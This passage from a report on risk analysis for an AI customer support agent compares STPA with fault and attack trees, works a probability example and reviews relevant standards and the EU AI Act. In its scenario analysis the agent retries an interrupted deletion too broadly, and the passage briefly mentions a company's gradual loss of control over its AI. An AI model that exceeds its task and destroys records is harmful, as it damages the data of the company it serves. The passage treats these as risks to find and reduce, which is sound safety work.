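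The paper's own example shows how easily an adaptation can go wrong. Its top event is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, and it joins four causes with AND and OR but no brackets. Under the usual rule that AND is evaluated before OR, a platform's recommendation algorithm could destabilise the election by itself, by amplifying the content. That is surely not the intended meaning, and drawing the gates would have exposed the problem.

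The two papers disagree less than their choices of method suggest, since Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the methods they recommend adapting. Touzet and colleagues want figures that a regulator can compare with a limit, whereas Carlucci and colleagues refuse to produce figures from public documents alone. A company that runs its own support agent is better placed than either group, because it can test the agent and practise restoring the backup.

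How well a tree works also depends on the system. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that general-purpose AI can strain methods designed for bounded, predictable systems. The support agent is hard to predict, but its credential and tools limit what it can damage. The top event is also clear, since the company either can restore the records or can't. A tree suits this system much better than it would suit a company's gradual loss of control over its own AI.

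It therefore makes sense to use STPA to find scenarios and a tree to calculate their probabilities. In the interrupted deletion scenario, suppose staff interrupt a legitimate deletion in one month out of five, and the agent then retries too broadly one time in 20. The analysts add an AND gate over these two events, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and put it under the OR gate for "a mass deletion starts". The monthly risk rises from 0.0035 to 0.0041. The scenario is worth fixing if the repair takes little work, perhaps just rewording one message, but halving F3 would reduce the risk more.

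The converted tree no longer shows who sends commands to whom or how long the feedback takes, so the analysts should keep the control diagram beside it. They should also return to the diagram whenever the agent gets a new tool, since each new command needs its own row of questions. If they find a loop or a slow drift with STPA, they should record it separately instead of forcing it into a gate.

No published test shows that combining STPA with attack trees and fault trees finds more problems in an AI agent or leads to better decisions about it. The case for combining them is that STPA produces scenarios without likelihoods, while a tree calculates likelihoods only for events that somebody has already found.

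### What standards and law require

A reviewer may also have to judge whether an analysis meets a standard or a legal duty. Many of these standards and laws call for a company to address both safety and security, but that alone does not require a combined tree.

According to *On Computer-Aided Techniques for Supporting Safety and Security Co-Engineering* (2019), the guidelines SAE J3061 for cars and ED-202A for aircraft recommend that safety and security engineers exchange information, but don't specify which information or how to exchange it.

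A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) reports that the UK's National Protective Security Authority considers a safety case incomplete if it ignores the effects of security. Because this condition applies to the result, a company could meet it with a separate attack tree, as long as it used the findings to revise the safety argument.

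The international standards divide the work in a similar way. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in them. IEC TR 63069 covers safety and security together in industrial automation, but as a technical report it offers guidance rather than requirements. None of the three requires a combined tree. Ziosi and colleagues note that IEC 31010, the general standard on ways to assess risk, lists fault trees as one technique among many. They add that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems and address narrower ones.

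Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to address both safety and security. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand errors, faults and attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses, but it doesn't prescribe a method of analysis. An ordinary customer support agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a similar agent that helps decide who receives public benefits could. The duties begin on different dates for different kinds of system, and the current text of the Act gives the dates.

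A company with two separate trees can therefore comply if it can show that each team used the other's findings. The reviewer should still ask for a list of the mixed cut sets.
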